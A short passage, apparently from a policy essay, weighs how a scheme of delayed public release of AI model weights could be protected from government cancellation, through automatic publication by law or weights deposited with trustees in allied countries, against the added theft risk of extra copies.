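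The combination is most vulnerable during the delay, when the government has the newest models and can cancel the promised release. A law could make publication automatic unless a court blocked it, so that officials could not stop it by doing nothing. Companies could also deposit the weights in advance with trustees in several allied countries, so that an order from one government would be less likely to stop publication. But each extra copy would give thieves another place to steal the model from before defenders were ready.
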